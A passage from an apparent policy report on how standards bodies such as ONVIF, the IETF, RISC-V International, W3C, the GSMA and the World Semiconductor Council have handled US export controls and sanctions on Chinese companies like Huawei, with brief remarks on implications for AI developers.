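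The restrictions lasted a long time. In July 2021, Honovich noted in reply to a question from Clavo (2021), *Are Still Hikvision, Dahua & Huawei Suspended From ONVIF Yet?*, that neither Hikvision nor Dahua had registered a product for more than a year. ONVIF restored full participation only after US law changed in September 2022, according to its *Media statement on member companies affected by U.S. Department of Commerce*. SDM's *Hikvision, Dahua Reinstated to Full ONVIF Standards Participation* reported that Huawei and four smaller listed companies regained their rights at the same time.

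### When Nokia stopped attending instead

In August 2021 the Finnish equipment maker Nokia paused its technical work in the O-RAN Alliance, which writes specifications that let mobile operators combine radio equipment from different suppliers. According to Total Telecom's *Nokia suspends O-RAN Alliance activity to avoid US penalties*, Nokia was worried about three Chinese participants: the chip designer Phytium and the software company Kindroid, which were on the Entity List, and the server maker Inspur, which was subject to a separate US ban on investment. Nokia feared penalties even though it isn't American, because the EAR apply to American technology wherever it is used.

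TelecomTV's *Nokia's O-RAN Alliance caution could be contagious* warned that other companies might follow Nokia. But Nokia soon resumed work, in September, after the Alliance changed its documents and procedures so that members could take part without breaking US law, according to TechRadar's *Nokia resumes work with the O-RAN Alliance*. An association could evidently solve some of the problem by changing its own rules. The US government had already created an exemption for standards work by 2021, but it hadn't helped Nokia because it applied only to Huawei.

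### How the US government repaired the rules

The government created that exemption in 2020 and has widened it twice, each time removing an obstacle that the previous version had left.

| Date | Whose presence it dealt with | What members could share | For what purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 (temporary) | Huawei and 68 affiliates | Whatever 5G standards work required | 5G standards in a recognised international body |
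| June 2020 | Huawei and 114 affiliates | Low-level technology | Developing or revising a standard in a "standards organization" |
| September 2022 | Companies listed under the Entity List's main provision | Low-level technology and software, and some encryption | A wider range of standards work, if the standard would be published |
| July 2024 | Anyone covered by the EAR's controls on particular users and uses | The same as in 2022 | The same, and work on standards already published |

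The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release of “Technology” to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020) created the exemption and withdrew the discouraging advisory opinion. Ross presented it as a way to keep American companies involved and said that the United States "will not cede leadership in global innovation", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce.

The 2020 exemption applied to Huawei but to no other listed company. It covered technology but not software, and only for writing or revising a standard. Giving Huawei a software tool to test finished cameras met neither condition, which is probably why ONVIF continued to restrict Huawei for two more years.

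In 2022 the bureau began to base the exemption on what an organisation's members were doing, rather than on what kind of organisation it was. It introduced the term "standards-related activity", which includes checking whether products conform to a standard, and extended the exemption to most of the Entity List. But since June 2020 it had added more than 400 organisations to the list under provisions that the exemption still didn't cover. An American company might be able to speak freely in front of one listed Chinese company but not another, so it had to keep checking who was at each meeting.

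The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) removed that problem by changing the exemption's legal form so that, since July 2024, qualifying information isn't subject to the EAR at all. If so, it doesn't matter which of the EAR's lists a recipient is on, and an association doesn't need to screen its members for this purpose.

### The test in section 734.10

The exemption is now in section 734.10 of the EAR. To qualify, companies must release the information for a standards-related activity. This means developing, adopting or applying a standard, which includes revising it, interpreting it or testing products against it. The release must also pass a two-part test.

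One part concerns the technology or software itself, which must fall into at least one of these groups:

- It is "EAR99", the label for anything that the EAR cover but the bureau's detailed control list doesn't name.
- It is on the control list for anti-terrorism reasons only.
- It is one of several specified kinds of encryption technology or software. Without this group many communications standards would fail the test, since they need encryption to be secure.

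The other part requires that the standard is already published or that the participants intend to publish it. A body can still meet this condition if it charges for its standards, or if it gives them only to members but lets any interested person join by paying dues.

An American engineer might show a 3GPP working group, with Huawei's delegates present, how a new radio feature performs in simulation. If the technology is in one of the three groups, the engineer needs no licence, because 3GPP will publish the resulting specification. If the engineer then explained an advanced chip-making process that the control list restricts for national security reasons, that disclosure would fail the first part of the test, and an intention to publish would not change that.

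### Was losing leadership really the greater risk?

The bureau justified the 2024 rule on security grounds. It reported that American companies had stopped sharing information in standards bodies because listed companies other than Huawei were taking part, and that some bodies had come to see the United States as a poor place to meet. It argued that if Americans withdrew, foreign companies would write standards that American manufacturers would have to follow, and concluded that this danger "far outweighs" the risk of releasing low-level technology to listed companies.

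The evidence for this was weaker than the confident language suggests. The bureau relied on nine relevant comments on its 2022 rule, some from standards organisations and their members, which had an obvious interest in looser controls. One commenter expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting that a listed company might attend. Another said it would have to reorganise its working groups to separate exempt discussions from other business. The bureau didn't estimate how much information companies had withheld or identify a standard that had turned out worse for American industry.

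Still, its description of how companies behaved is credible, because Nokia and ONVIF had publicly done what the commenters described. The exemption was also designed to limit the risk on the other side, since it leaves out the most sensitive technology. Ross, who served under Donald Trump, made the argument about leadership in 2020, and the Biden administration repeated it in 2022 and 2024, although the two administrations disagreed about a great deal.

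Congress may be less tolerant of Huawei's memberships. Of Huawei's affiliates, the 2019 listing named only those outside the United States, so it didn't include Futurewei, the American subsidiary that the House Select Committee on the CCP later made accusations against. The committee's members object to Chinese influence over standards, which the export rules were not designed to prevent.

### Does the exemption cover incident sharing?

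Standards bodies also warn their members about attacks and newly found flaws, and some asked the bureau to exempt these warnings too. One commenter said its organisation was missing urgent information about cyber incidents, threats and vulnerabilities because exchanging it didn't count as a standards-related activity. Another pointed out that large Chinese companies also discover flaws and might keep quiet about them if excluded from standards bodies. Others asked the bureau to exempt members' discussions of emerging issues, whether or not they concerned a standard.

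The bureau replied that it agreed with most of the comments on its definition, but the changes it described addressed other requests, such as covering work on standards already published. The adopted definition still covers only actions taken to develop, maintain or apply a standard. In its reply about cyber incidents, the bureau repeated only that activities meeting this definition were exempt.

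So a member that reports a weakness in a published encryption standard to get it fixed should be covered if the technical details pass the test. A member that describes how attackers got into its own network, with no standard at issue, is not covered. It may still be able to share the information if it is already public or contains no technology in the legal sense, as with a bare warning that an attack is under way. Somebody has to work that out before each disclosure, probably with a lawyer and in the middle of an emergency.

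A body might try to get round this by publishing a standard for incident reports and arguing that any member who files one is applying the standard. The definition is broad enough to make this argument possible, but the bureau has not endorsed it in any of its replies. The details of each incident would also still have to be low-level technology.

For AI developers, this is the most important limit on the exemption. Under section 734.10, Chinese and American companies could together write a public standard for testing AI models. But to exchange confidential accounts of their models' failures, they would need another legal basis for sharing any controlled technology in those accounts.

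### The Affiliates Rule

The 2024 rule is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately but the bureau can revise it in response to comments. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Issues New Rule to Remove Export Control Barriers for Standards-Setting Activities* gave 16 September 2024 as the comment deadline. The bureau's published text on the scope of the EAR still includes the exemption. Since then, there has been a larger change to which companies count as listed.

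At present, a listing doesn't automatically apply to a company's subsidiaries. The Affiliates Rule, which the bureau issued in September 2025, would extend the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. For example, a joint venture 60% owned by a listed Chinese company would face the same restrictions as that company, even if it weren't listed itself.

The Bureau of Industry and Security has suspended the rule until 10 January 2027. It plans to consider the public comments in later rulemaking, so the rule may differ from the original when it returns.

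If the rule returns, standards bodies should be little affected, because information that passes the test in section 734.10 is outside the EAR whoever receives it. Groups that exchange unpublished technical details for other reasons would need to find out who owns each Chinese member, and a sale of shares could create a licence requirement for a company that previously received everything without one.

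## Why do internet standards groups stay open to listed companies?

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) did not change how it works when the US government put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019. It has no company members to suspend, and because its participants work in public, it has almost nothing to withhold from them. Two other bodies have dealt with political risk partly through their legal structure. RISC-V International, which maintains a chip standard, moved from the United States to Switzerland, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) opened an office in China. Legal structure gives weaker protection than openness, because American members must obey US export law wherever a body is based.

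### How the IETF works

The IETF does most of its technical work in working groups, and had 138 of them in 2025. Suppose a Huawei engineer finds a way for routers to recover faster when a cable breaks. She writes it up as an Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit, and announces it on the working group's mailing list. Engineers from Cisco or Google can object on the same list, and anyone can read the exchange in the list's archive. If the group adopts the draft, it revises the text until the chairs judge that there is rough consensus. The IETF then publishes the result free of charge as an RFC, its name for a finished document. A standard starts as a "proposed standard", and *IETF protocol suite for the Internet of Things* (2020) explains that it can become a full Internet standard only after several implementations have been shown to work together.

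Huawei appears in the IETF's process only as the engineer's employer. To exclude the company, the IETF would have to bar its employees individually, and they could still read every draft. ONVIF could cut Huawei off because only members had access to ONVIF's drafts.

### What US law can reach

The IETF Administration LLC, an American company, handles the IETF's money and contracts. Two weeks after Huawei's listing, it announced that it had taken legal advice. IETF LLC's *Compliance with Recent U.S. Export Regulations* (2019) called the export rules "largely inapplicable" because the exemption for published information generally covers anything submitted for open publication. This argument didn't depend on the temporary licence for 5G standards.

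In June a participant on a public mailing list asked about the letter in which 26 consortia sought an exemption for standards work. The LLC's chair, Jason Livingood (2019), replied that the IETF hadn't signed, partly because its open processes, participation and publishing put it in a different position from many other organisations.

The LLC did acknowledge "corner cases" and told contributors who might be affected to consult their own lawyers. For example, engineers who discuss an unpublished chip design over dinner at an IETF meeting aren't submitting it for publication.

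In 2021 contributors asked whether the Treasury's separate sanctions kept people from some countries out of the IETF. IETF LLC (2021) answered that these sanctions concern transactions, whereas most IETF activity is "fundamentally speech". It said it knew of no case in which the sanctions had stopped anyone from taking part, but they may still have deterred people, since anyone who stayed away out of caution would leave no record. IETF LLC said that if a case arose, it could avoid the problematic payment, apply for a licence or even treat the matter as a legal dispute over free expression.

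Sanctions can affect a standards group's funding. Under its *OFAC Compliance Policy* (2022), IETF LLC checks everyone with whom it plans a contract or transaction against the Treasury's lists. Huawei sponsors the IETF as a Global Host. If the Treasury froze Huawei's assets, the IETF would probably lose that sponsorship, but by IETF LLC's reading of the law, Huawei's engineers could keep posting drafts.

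### Chinese authors and candidates

China became a large contributor to the IETF well before the sanctions. *China*, a 2013 blog post by the IETF's chair, predicted that the country would soon be second only to the United States in the number of people writing new RFCs. Chinese engineers were already chairing working groups and sitting on the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the internet's overall design. In November 2020, 18 months after Huawei's listing, Chinese companies and universities sent the second-largest group of participants to an IETF meeting, according to *Diversity at any price?* by CENTR, an association of European domain registries. Two candidates for IETF chair that year worked for Huawei's subsidiary Futurewei, although neither got the post. The job is nearly full-time, so a candidate needs an employer willing to pay for it. A company that can't join the IETF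 can still gain influence there by paying people to do the IETF's work.

More recent figures are harder to interpret. The IETF's summary of 2025 counts 3,112 authors of Internet-Drafts. It puts only 11.2% of participants in Asia, compared with 40.6% in Europe and 35.9% in North America. These shares probably come from a survey, since they include people who gave no answer. If Chinese engineers respond less often than others, the shares understate their presence.

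In July 2025, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding presented data suggesting that American and Chinese participants have become more interdependent. In the title of his talk, which Castro's *Two decades of IETF affiliations* advertises, he claimed that interdependence between the two economies "has not declined — it has standardized!" His audience questioned whether joint authorship of RFCs measures economic ties. Joint authorship is better evidence for the narrower claim that engineers from both countries still write standards together.

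CNNIC, China's internet registry, hosted the IETF's March 2026 meeting in Shenzhen, Huawei's home city. The IETF (2026) lists 1,850 registrations, 813 of them in person, while *IETF 125 post-meeting survey* (Gohil and Mustafa, 2026) counts 1,515 registered participants.

### The New IP dispute

In September 2019 Huawei and two state-owned operators, China Mobile and China Unicom, asked the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) to start designing a successor to the internet's basic protocols. The ITU is a United Nations agency whose members are governments, though companies can also take part. *An analysis of the "New IP" proposal to the ITU-T* (Sharp, 2020) lists China's industry ministry as a fourth proposer. The Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the IETF, instead lists CAICT, a research institute under that ministry. Either way, the proposal had official Chinese backing.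 It came four months after Huawei's listing but wasn't simply a reaction, because the ITU had set up a group to study the networks of 2030 in 2018.

The existing Internet Protocol (IP) divides data into packets, each with a numerical address. Any network that can carry the packets can join the internet, but IP doesn't guarantee when they will arrive. The proposers of "New IP" argued that engineers had designed the existing system for telephones and computers only, that new kinds of network risked becoming "islands", and that security needed improvement. New IP would have built-in security, guaranteed delivery times and addresses of varying length, which might identify a device, a person or a piece of content. Huawei expected holographic calls and remote surgery to need such features.

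The IETF's engineers thought most of the New IP proposal unnecessary. Their *Response to "LS on New IP, Shaping Future Network"* (2020) pointed out that billions of devices other than phones and computers already used the internet. Linking different kinds of network had also been the internet's purpose from the start. Sharp describes a 1977 demonstration that joined radio, satellite and landline networks.

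Guaranteed delivery wasn't new either. The IETF had standardised ways to reserve network capacity in the 1990s, and some private networks used them. But operators never offered the service across the whole internet, largely because it was complex and costly to run across networks with different owners, who would have had to agree on billing. A new protocol wouldn't solve those problems. It also couldn't deliver the fastest promised response times over long distances, because light travels only about 300 km in a millisecond.

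The IETF also argued that New IP would create the isolated networks it was supposed to prevent. Networks using different kinds of address can communicate only if something translates between them, and translation makes connections slower and more fragile. Sharp adds that tens of billions of devices would have to work with the new system, when networks were still moving from one version of IP to the next after decades.

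Other critics worried about control. In *Do We Need a New IP?*, written for RIPE NCC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, Hogewoning warned that the proposal would let central authorities instruct equipment inside the network to block a particular flow of data. Today's internet leaves most control to the devices at either end. He based his warning on presentations because the proposers had not published a specification that anyone could build or test.

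The choice of forum caused as much opposition as the design. Governments decide at the ITU, while anyone who knows the subject can argue against a draft at the IETF. The IETF controls changes to IP and asked the ITU not to accept proposals to alter the protocol until the IETF had discussed them. Nobody had formally submitted New IP to the IETF. Badran (2022) wrote in *Internet Evolution Approaches* that the ITU's group on 2030 networks had no formal engagement with other standards bodies. Hogewoning reported that staff from Huawei and Futurewei had said several times that they saw New IP as a chance to make internet governance more top-down.

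The IETF had an obvious interest in keeping control of its most important standard. The opposition of European telecoms operators is more telling, because the ITU is their traditional forum and they might have been able to charge for guaranteed delivery. Their association, ETNO, rejected the proposal because it feared that operators would have to replace equipment before it had paid for itself.

Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, replied that New IP was "a purely technical subject" and asked people not to politicise it, according to CnTechPost's *Huawei rotating chairman* (2020). He said it was still at the research stage, that scientists in countries such as Italy, Britain and Canada were free to take part, and that industry needed shorter delays than IP could offer. His reply doesn't explain why a research topic needed a project across the whole of the ITU's standards arm, or why Huawei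 hadn't taken it to the IETF.

In July 2020 Huawei renamed the plan "Future Vertical Communication Networks" without changing its substance. That December two ITU study groups refused to take it on and agreed not to discuss it again until at least March 2022. Parts of it came back in 2021 under names such as "polymorphic networking". Engineers also brought related ideas to the IETF, which published one as an informational RFC, but an IETF side meeting on addressing in November 2021 produced no concrete proposal. The IETF could credibly tell Huawei to bring its ideas to the IETF because it hadn't shut out Huawei's engineers the year before. If it had, the ITU would have been the natural place for them to go.

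### RISC-V's move to Switzerland

An instruction set is the list of basic commands that a processor can carry out, such as adding two numbers. Software compiled for one instruction set won't run directly on a chip built for another. Companies such as Arm and Intel control the main commercial ones, and export rules can stop a Chinese chip maker from getting a licence. RISC-V, which researchers at Berkeley began developing in 2010, is free for anyone to use. That makes it attractive to Chinese companies and worries some members of Congress.

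The foundation that maintained RISC-V first mentioned leaving the United States in December 2018, five months before Huawei's listing. Its chief executive, Calista Redmond, later said that members around the world would be "a lot more comfortable" if it weren't incorporated in the US, according to South China Morning Post's *US-based chip tech group moving to Switzerland over trade curb fears*. It became a Swiss association in March 2020. RISC-V International says that US export controls had never restricted RISC-V, and that the move "does not circumvent any existing restrictions" but reduces uncertainty.

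The move drew the attention of the politicians whose interference members had feared. In a November 2023 letter, lawmakers from both parties suggested that the move might have been an attempt to avoid US restrictions. The letter, published by the House China Select Committee (2023), asked the Commerce Department to consider requiring Americans to get a licence before working with China on RISC-V. The department answered that it was reviewing the risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *US investigates China's access to RISC-V*.

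In September 2025 Senator Mark Warner proposed a narrower measure, urging the department to consider using its deemed export powers when American companies contribute to projects in which listed companies hold governance roles (Warner 2025). He also named several AI-related bodies with Chinese members, including the PyTorch Foundation, which oversees widely used software for building AI models.

In November 2026, six of the 22 directors listed by RISC-V International came from Chinese companies or institutes. The board included directors from Huawei and Phytium, which are both on the Entity List, as well as from Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Qualcomm. Warner wrote that Chinese companies made up nearly half of the board. Whether or not that was true in 2025, it was not true by November 2026.

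### What a new seat can't change

Moving to Switzerland protects RISC-V International from some risks. US Treasury sanctions bind the IETF's company because it is American, but they would not bind a Swiss association in the same way. If the US sanctioned a Chinese member, the association might be able to keep it, though it could have trouble finding a bank willing to handle that member's dues. Foreign members also no longer have to fear that a US court or agency will take control of the organisation.

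But RISC-V's move to Switzerland didn't change the export rules for its American members. An Nvidia engineer in a RISC-V working group with Huawei still relies on the exemption for published standards, which the Commerce Department could narrow. If it did, RISC-V would keep its Chinese members, but its American members might have to stop contributing.

Controls of this kind could only slow future work on RISC-V, because the specifications already released have permanent licences. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks controls on standards-setting are probably the only regulatory tool that might slow China's adoption of RISC-V. But American companies would also lose their say over a standard that Chinese companies would go on developing.

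### The W3C's office in Shenzhen

The W3C, which writes web standards such as HTML, has taken on more legal ties. It was an agreement among four host institutions, including Beihang University in Beijing, until January 2023, when it became a single non-profit incorporated in the United States. Chinese law lets a foreign non-profit register an office only after it has operated abroad for two years, so the new W3C had to wait until 2025 to qualify.

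The W3C's China office opened on 18 April 2026, and Huawei and Tencent, both W3C members, attended the ceremony. W3C (2026) says the office's primary role is legal compliance and describes it as a branch of the American organisation, whose board approved it unanimously. The office therefore does not shield the W3C from US law. If the US Treasury sanctioned Huawei, the W3C would probably have to stop accepting the company's dues. The office gives the W3C a lawful basis for working in China, and in exchange the Chinese authorities gain an entity they can regulate or close.

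The IETF has no office in China, but it had to deal with Chinese law a month earlier for its Shenzhen meeting. It promises unfiltered internet access at its meetings, and Chinese law sets conditions on this. Four days before the meeting, the IETF (2026) was still telling participants how to log in. Chinese participants had to register under their real identities to use the network, and the IETF apologised for the late changes.

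## How does the GSMA hold American and Chinese firms together?

The GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators, works much less openly than the IETF. Its working groups are mainly for members, and the GSMA's articles of association (2018) treat their output as confidential unless expressly marked unrestricted. AT&T and Verizon nevertheless share its board with China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, three state-owned operators that the US government has largely pushed out of the American market. They stay together mainly because every operator needs the others' help to serve customers who travel. The GSMA also seems to have kept quiet about most US action against its Chinese members, though in 2019 it publicly opposed banning Huawei.

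### Who runs the GSMA

The GSMA is an association under Swiss law with its seat in Zurich. It dates from 1995, according to graph.swiss' *GSM Association*. Much of its management is in London, and a GSMA privacy notice (2026) gives a London address as its registered office. Its articles commit it to promoting mobile networks and international roaming, lobbying for its members, and running trade shows and technical services.

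Operators have more rights than equipment makers. The GSMA's regulations (2026) reserve the powers of its general assembly for companies that run networks and for government telecoms administrations. Equipment makers such as Huawei and Ericsson join as industry members, so they can contribute to working groups but have no vote in the assembly. Under the 2018 articles, each operator has votes in proportion to the dues it pays. The association represented more than 750 operators and almost 400 other companies in 2021, according to *5G global standards won't split despite scrutiny of Chinese telecoms gear makers* (Che, 2021).

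The board consists of 25 operators and the GSMA's director general, who can't vote. More than half of the seats go to the largest operator groups. The GSMA ranks every group by connections and by revenue, then adds the two ranks. A group that came first for connections and fourth for revenue would score five, and the groups with the lowest scores get these seats. The remaining seats rotate, with a preference for regions that have few representatives. The outgoing board makes the final selection. The assembly then ratifies the whole list at once, so its members can't reject individual companies.

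This system favours the Chinese operators because they are so large. TelecomLead's *GSMA board members* lists all three on the 2015–16 board, along with AT&T. The same four companies appear in the GSMA's lists for 2021–22 and 2023–24. GSMA (2024) names them again, along with Verizon, for the current term, which ends this month. The announcement came in October 2024, a few weeks after reports that hackers linked to the Chinese state had broken into the networks of AT&T and Verizon.

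All five companies will also be on the next board, according to *GSMA公布新一届董事会成员* (2026), a report by the Chinese trade outlet C114通信网. Gopal Vittal of the Indian operator Bharti Airtel has been re-elected as chair until the end of 2028, IANS reported in *GSMA re-elects Gopal Vittal as chair for 2027-28 term* (2026).

The rules would make it hard to expel a Chinese operator. Under the 2018 articles, expulsion requires the support of 71% of the board, or at least 18 of its 25 operators, and the member must have broken the rules or harmed the association unreasonably. Suspending a company's right to a board seat is easier, since it takes only a simple majority and the company can't vote on its own suspension. The rules therefore wouldn't keep the Chinese companies on the board for long if most operators wanted them off.

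The GSMA also earns money from its events. The largest is the annual Mobile World Congress in Barcelona, which drew nearly 105,000 attendees and 2,900 exhibitors, sponsors and partners this year (GSMA, 2026). The GSMA runs a sister event in Shanghai. The articles list trade shows alongside dues as a source of income but don't give the proportions. Huawei has long been one of the largest exhibitors in Barcelona, so the GSMA has a financial reason to keep the company as well as a technical one.

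### Why operators need one another

When a China Mobile customer lands in Chicago and switches on her phone, it might connect to AT&T, which has no record of her. AT&T's network checks with China Mobile's that she is a genuine subscriber. If she is, AT&T carries her calls and data, records her usage and charges China Mobile, which charges her.

For roaming to work, the two companies need compatible networks and the same format for billing records. The GSMA maintains that format, along with model contracts for roaming. Among 750 operators there are about 280,000 possible pairs, too many for each to invent its own arrangements.

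Operators also depend on the GSMA to identify devices. Every phone has a 15-digit identity number, and the first eight digits show its model. The GSMA controls the allocation of those eight digits, so a new model from Shenzhen doesn't get the same ones as a model from Seoul. The GSMA also keeps a shared list of stolen phones, which lets operators block phones that thieves have taken abroad. The ITU sets the format of telephone numbers, but operators still have to agree on how their networks will handle those numbers when a customer roams.

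Roaming creates opportunities for fraud too. A criminal can take a SIM card abroad and use it to call expensive numbers he owns. The foreign operator charges the home operator for these calls, even if the home operator never recovers the money. Operators therefore send one another records of roaming calls within hours, so the home operator can cut off a suspicious card. The GSMA's fraud and security group also lets operators compare methods.

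These arrangements require little political trust. AT&T and China Mobile barely compete for customers, and a company that shares a warning about a stolen phone or a fraudulent card reveals little that could be used against it. Both companies would lose if the arrangements failed, because their customers' phones would stop working in the other country. AI developers have no equivalent of roaming, since an American company's chatbot works just as well without any contact with Alibaba.

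### Testing as an alternative to banning Huawei

In early 2019 the US government was pressing its allies to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks. The GSMA asked European governments not to disrupt the supply of equipment, and proposed that they agree on a common system for testing it. In June it estimated that a ban on Chinese suppliers would add about €55 billion to the cost of 5G in Europe and delay it by some 18 months.

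The GSMA was not neutral about that number, because many of its European members had bought from Huawei for years and would have had to pay to replace the equipment under a ban. Their interest in avoiding one explains why an association with American directors could oppose American policy. AT&T and Verizon didn't depend on Huawei, so they had little at stake in the dispute.

The GSMA already had a testing system of its own, the Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS), which it developed with 3GPP. NESAS is voluntary and open to any maker of network infrastructure, according to the GSMA, wherever it is based. A company goes through it in this order:

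1. An auditing firm working for the GSMA examines how the company designs, builds and updates its products. NCC Group (2022), a British security company, said it was one of only two firms appointed to do this. The company has to complete this audit before any of its products can go forward.
2. A laboratory then tests a particular product, such as a base station, using security tests that 3GPP has written. It also looks for evidence that the company followed the audited procedures when it made that product. The GSMA requires laboratories to hold an international accreditation, ISO 17025, but lets the company choose among those it has authorised.
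3. The company receives a report, which it can show to customers. The GSMA publishes a list of the companies and products that have been through the scheme.

*Standards Driven Security Assurance for Mobile Networks*, a paper on the design of NESAS, explains that cost, effort and complexity mattered as well as effectiveness, because companies around the world had to be willing to use it. One shared assessment also saves a manufacturer from facing a different one in every country. The drawback of this broad support is that the industry has a large say in how it is examined. A group of operators, equipment makers, auditors and laboratories maintains the rules, according to GSMA's *NESAS Overview* (2023). A manufacturer also chooses its own laboratory and might prefer a lenient one, although accreditation should limit this leniency.

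### What Huawei's results prove

Huawei and ZTE, the two large Chinese manufacturers, passed the audit for the GSMA's Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS) in 2020, as did Ericsson and Nokia, according to the GSMA statement in TelecomTV's *GSMA announces progress on network equipment security assurance scheme*. Huawei equipment later passed the product stage. The products included 5G and 4G base stations and several parts of the core network, according to TechTrendsKE's *huawei 5g passes gsma network equipment security assurance scheme*, which relied on Huawei's account. TelecomLead's *Huawei 5G network passes GSMA’s security assurance scheme* reports that NESAS covers 20 assessment categories.

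These results show that Huawei had sound development procedures on paper and in the samples the auditors saw, and that particular versions of its products passed a known set of tests. The products could still have serious flaws. The results also don't show whether Huawei is more or less safe than its competitors, since all four of the largest manufacturers passed the audit.

TechRadar's *Huawei passes first phase of GSMA 5G security tests* noted that Britain was banning Huawei from 5G at about the time the audit result came out. Critics mainly feared that the Chinese government could order Huawei to spy on a network or shut it down, and were less worried about the company's procedures. China's 2017 intelligence law obliges organisations to assist state intelligence work, although Huawei denies that anyone could make it tamper with customers' equipment. A laboratory can test the software a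 manufacturer submits, but not an update the manufacturer might be ordered to send five years later.

Britain had already tried a much more thorough inspection. From 2010 a centre in Banbury examined Huawei's products and their source code. Huawei paid for the centre, and British intelligence officials oversaw it. In 2019 its oversight board reported serious defects in Huawei's software engineering and could offer only limited assurance about long-term risks. British officials blamed the defects on poor engineering, not the Chinese state. When Britain decided on its ban in July 2020, the immediate reason was new US sanctions, not the inspection results. The sanctions would cut Huawei off from the chips it used, which made its future products harder to vouch for.

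The European Union's 2020 guidance on 5G security recommended technical standards and certification, and separately asked governments to judge whether a foreign state could interfere with a supplier. NESAS can help with the technical part, which matters because a hostile state can exploit flaws in equipment without controlling its manufacturer. Hackers broke into AT&T and Verizon, for example, even though the largest American operators don't use Huawei equipment.

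### US measures against the Chinese operators

The US began acting against China's operators at about the same time as it began its campaign against Huawei. In May 2019 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecoms, refused China Mobile a licence to provide international services. It revoked China Telecom's authorisation in October 2021 and China Unicom's in January 2022, citing the risk that the Chinese government could exploit the companies.

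The three operators also lost access to American investors. In 2020 the Defense Department put their parent companies on its list of firms linked to the Chinese military, and a presidential order that November barred Americans from investing in firms on the list. The New York Stock Exchange stopped trading in the three operators' shares in January 2021.

In 2025 the FCC turned to equipment. In May it voted to stop recognising testing laboratories controlled by foreign adversaries, and in October it voted to refuse approval to new devices containing parts from companies it considers a security threat, such as Huawei. These rules affected manufacturers and laboratories more than operators.

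The FCC's plans for 2026 were more closely related to the GSMA's own work. It proposed to ban American carriers from connecting their networks directly to those of the Chinese operators to exchange traffic. China Unicom's US subsidiary objected that Chinese operators were the main gateways for traffic between the two countries. *China Unicom and US telecom group file objections* (Qi 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that a major American telecoms trade group also objected.

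On 19 November the FCC voted to end the three operators' direct access to US phone numbers. It presented this as a way to stop "bad actors" behind illegal automated calls (The Straits Times, *China slams ‘malicious’ US ban on telecom firms’ phone number access*, 2026) and also cited national security (Business Standard, *China opposes ban on Chinese telecoms' direct access to US phone numbers*, 2026). The decision concerns numbers for internet-based calls, and Chinese experts expected it to do little direct financial harm (Zhang, *China urges US to revoke proposed telecom restrictions*, 2026). It shouldn't affect roaming, because Chinese visitors to the United States keep their Chinese numbers.

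The GSMA isn't known to have campaigned against any of these measures as it did against a European ban on Huawei. It may have objected privately, or in filings that attracted little attention. After its board met in New Delhi in October 2026, the GSMA said the discussions had focused on 5G, digital inclusion, scams and cooperation on 6G.

### Did silence keep the members together?

The GSMA has good reasons to stay out of these disputes. If it attacked the FCC's decisions, AT&T and Verizon would be funding a campaign against their own regulator, while endorsing the decisions would mean calling three of its own directors a security threat. Its rules make both easy to avoid, since the chair can exclude members with conflicting business interests from a meeting or put them in a separate group.

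But the GSMA spoke up for Huawei's customers in 2019, against the wishes of the US government, and its American directors stayed, so silence probably doesn't explain why the association held together. It seems to have spoken up then because a European ban on Huawei would have hurt many operators. The loss of a US licence hurt only the company that held it, so the GSMA had little to gain by taking up such a case. American members could also stay without much legal risk in the first months of the Huawei sanctions, because the temporary licence of May 2019 covered the GSMA's work on 5G standards.

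Most of the US measures didn't affect what members use the GSMA for. China Mobile could lose its New York stock listing and still exchange billing records with AT&T.

The proposed ban on interconnection would be a harder test because it would interfere with the service that gives American and Chinese operators their main reason to belong to the GSMA. Operators could probably still route roaming traffic through carriers in other countries, but this would cost more and add points of failure. The GSMA would then find it more difficult to stay silent.

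## Why do rival chip industries still meet every year?

Chip makers have no shared need like roaming, and US export controls restrict Chinese chip makers much more tightly than Chinese mobile operators. Even so, the American and Chinese industries have met every year since 2006 in the World Semiconductor Council (WSC). Its members have campaigned successfully against tariffs and agreed on common ways to measure pollution. They have made much less progress on subsidies, and their latest joint statements don't mention export controls.

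### How the council works

The United States and Japan spent much of the 1980s in dispute over chips, and a bilateral agreement governed their chip trade from 1986. When it expired in 1996, the two governments met in Vancouver and agreed to replace it with a council of chip companies and a parallel meeting of governments, now called the Governments/Authorities Meeting on Semiconductors (GAMS).

*International Cooperation in the Semiconductor Sector* (Wolff, 2022) is an insider's account. Wolff was trade counsel to the US industry association and drafted the council's charter with his Japanese counterpart. European Commission officials, suspicious of what the two countries might agree, stayed in another hotel, and Wolff kept them informed. The Korean and European associations joined at a meeting in Hawaii in April 1997, Taiwan's in 1999 and China's in 2006. Companies take part only as delegates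 of these six associations.

A steering committee of mid-level executives meets three times a year. In May or June, senior executives adopt a joint statement with recommendations, which the associations pass to their governments. Officials discuss the recommendations at GAMS in the autumn and normally issue a chair's summary in reply. The council cannot make governments act on its recommendations.

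Competition lawyers attend the council's meetings. At the earliest meetings of American and Japanese chief executives, Bob Galvin of Motorola had a former dean of the University of Chicago Law School sit in. The companies have good reason to be careful, since the US government fined Samsung and other memory makers in the 2000s for fixing prices. The council reviews the market using totals for whole regions and product types, which reveal little about any one company's plans.

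### What China had to do to join

The council wanted China as a member because it was a large market for chips and hoped to become a large producer. To join, China had to let chips in duty-free. It had largely met this condition by joining the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001 and signing up to the Information Technology Agreement, whose members remove tariffs on many electronic products.

Tax was a bigger obstacle. Liu (2006), in *Group set to join world council*, explains that China charged 17% value-added tax on imported chips, while a policy from 2000 capped the actual burden on domestic manufacturers at 3%. The council and the US association complained in 2003, and China dropped the policy in 2004. But the US government had by then brought a WTO case over it, the first any country had brought against China, so the council was not solely responsible for the change.

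In June 2006 the council and the Chinese association signed a memorandum in Beijing inviting the association to apply for membership. The association's chairman expected the Chinese government to ratify its membership "very soon", which shows how closely the state supervised a nominally private trade body. Brian Halla, the council's American chair that year, hoped that China's involvement would help with intellectual property and trade barriers, according to Semiconductor Digest (2006).

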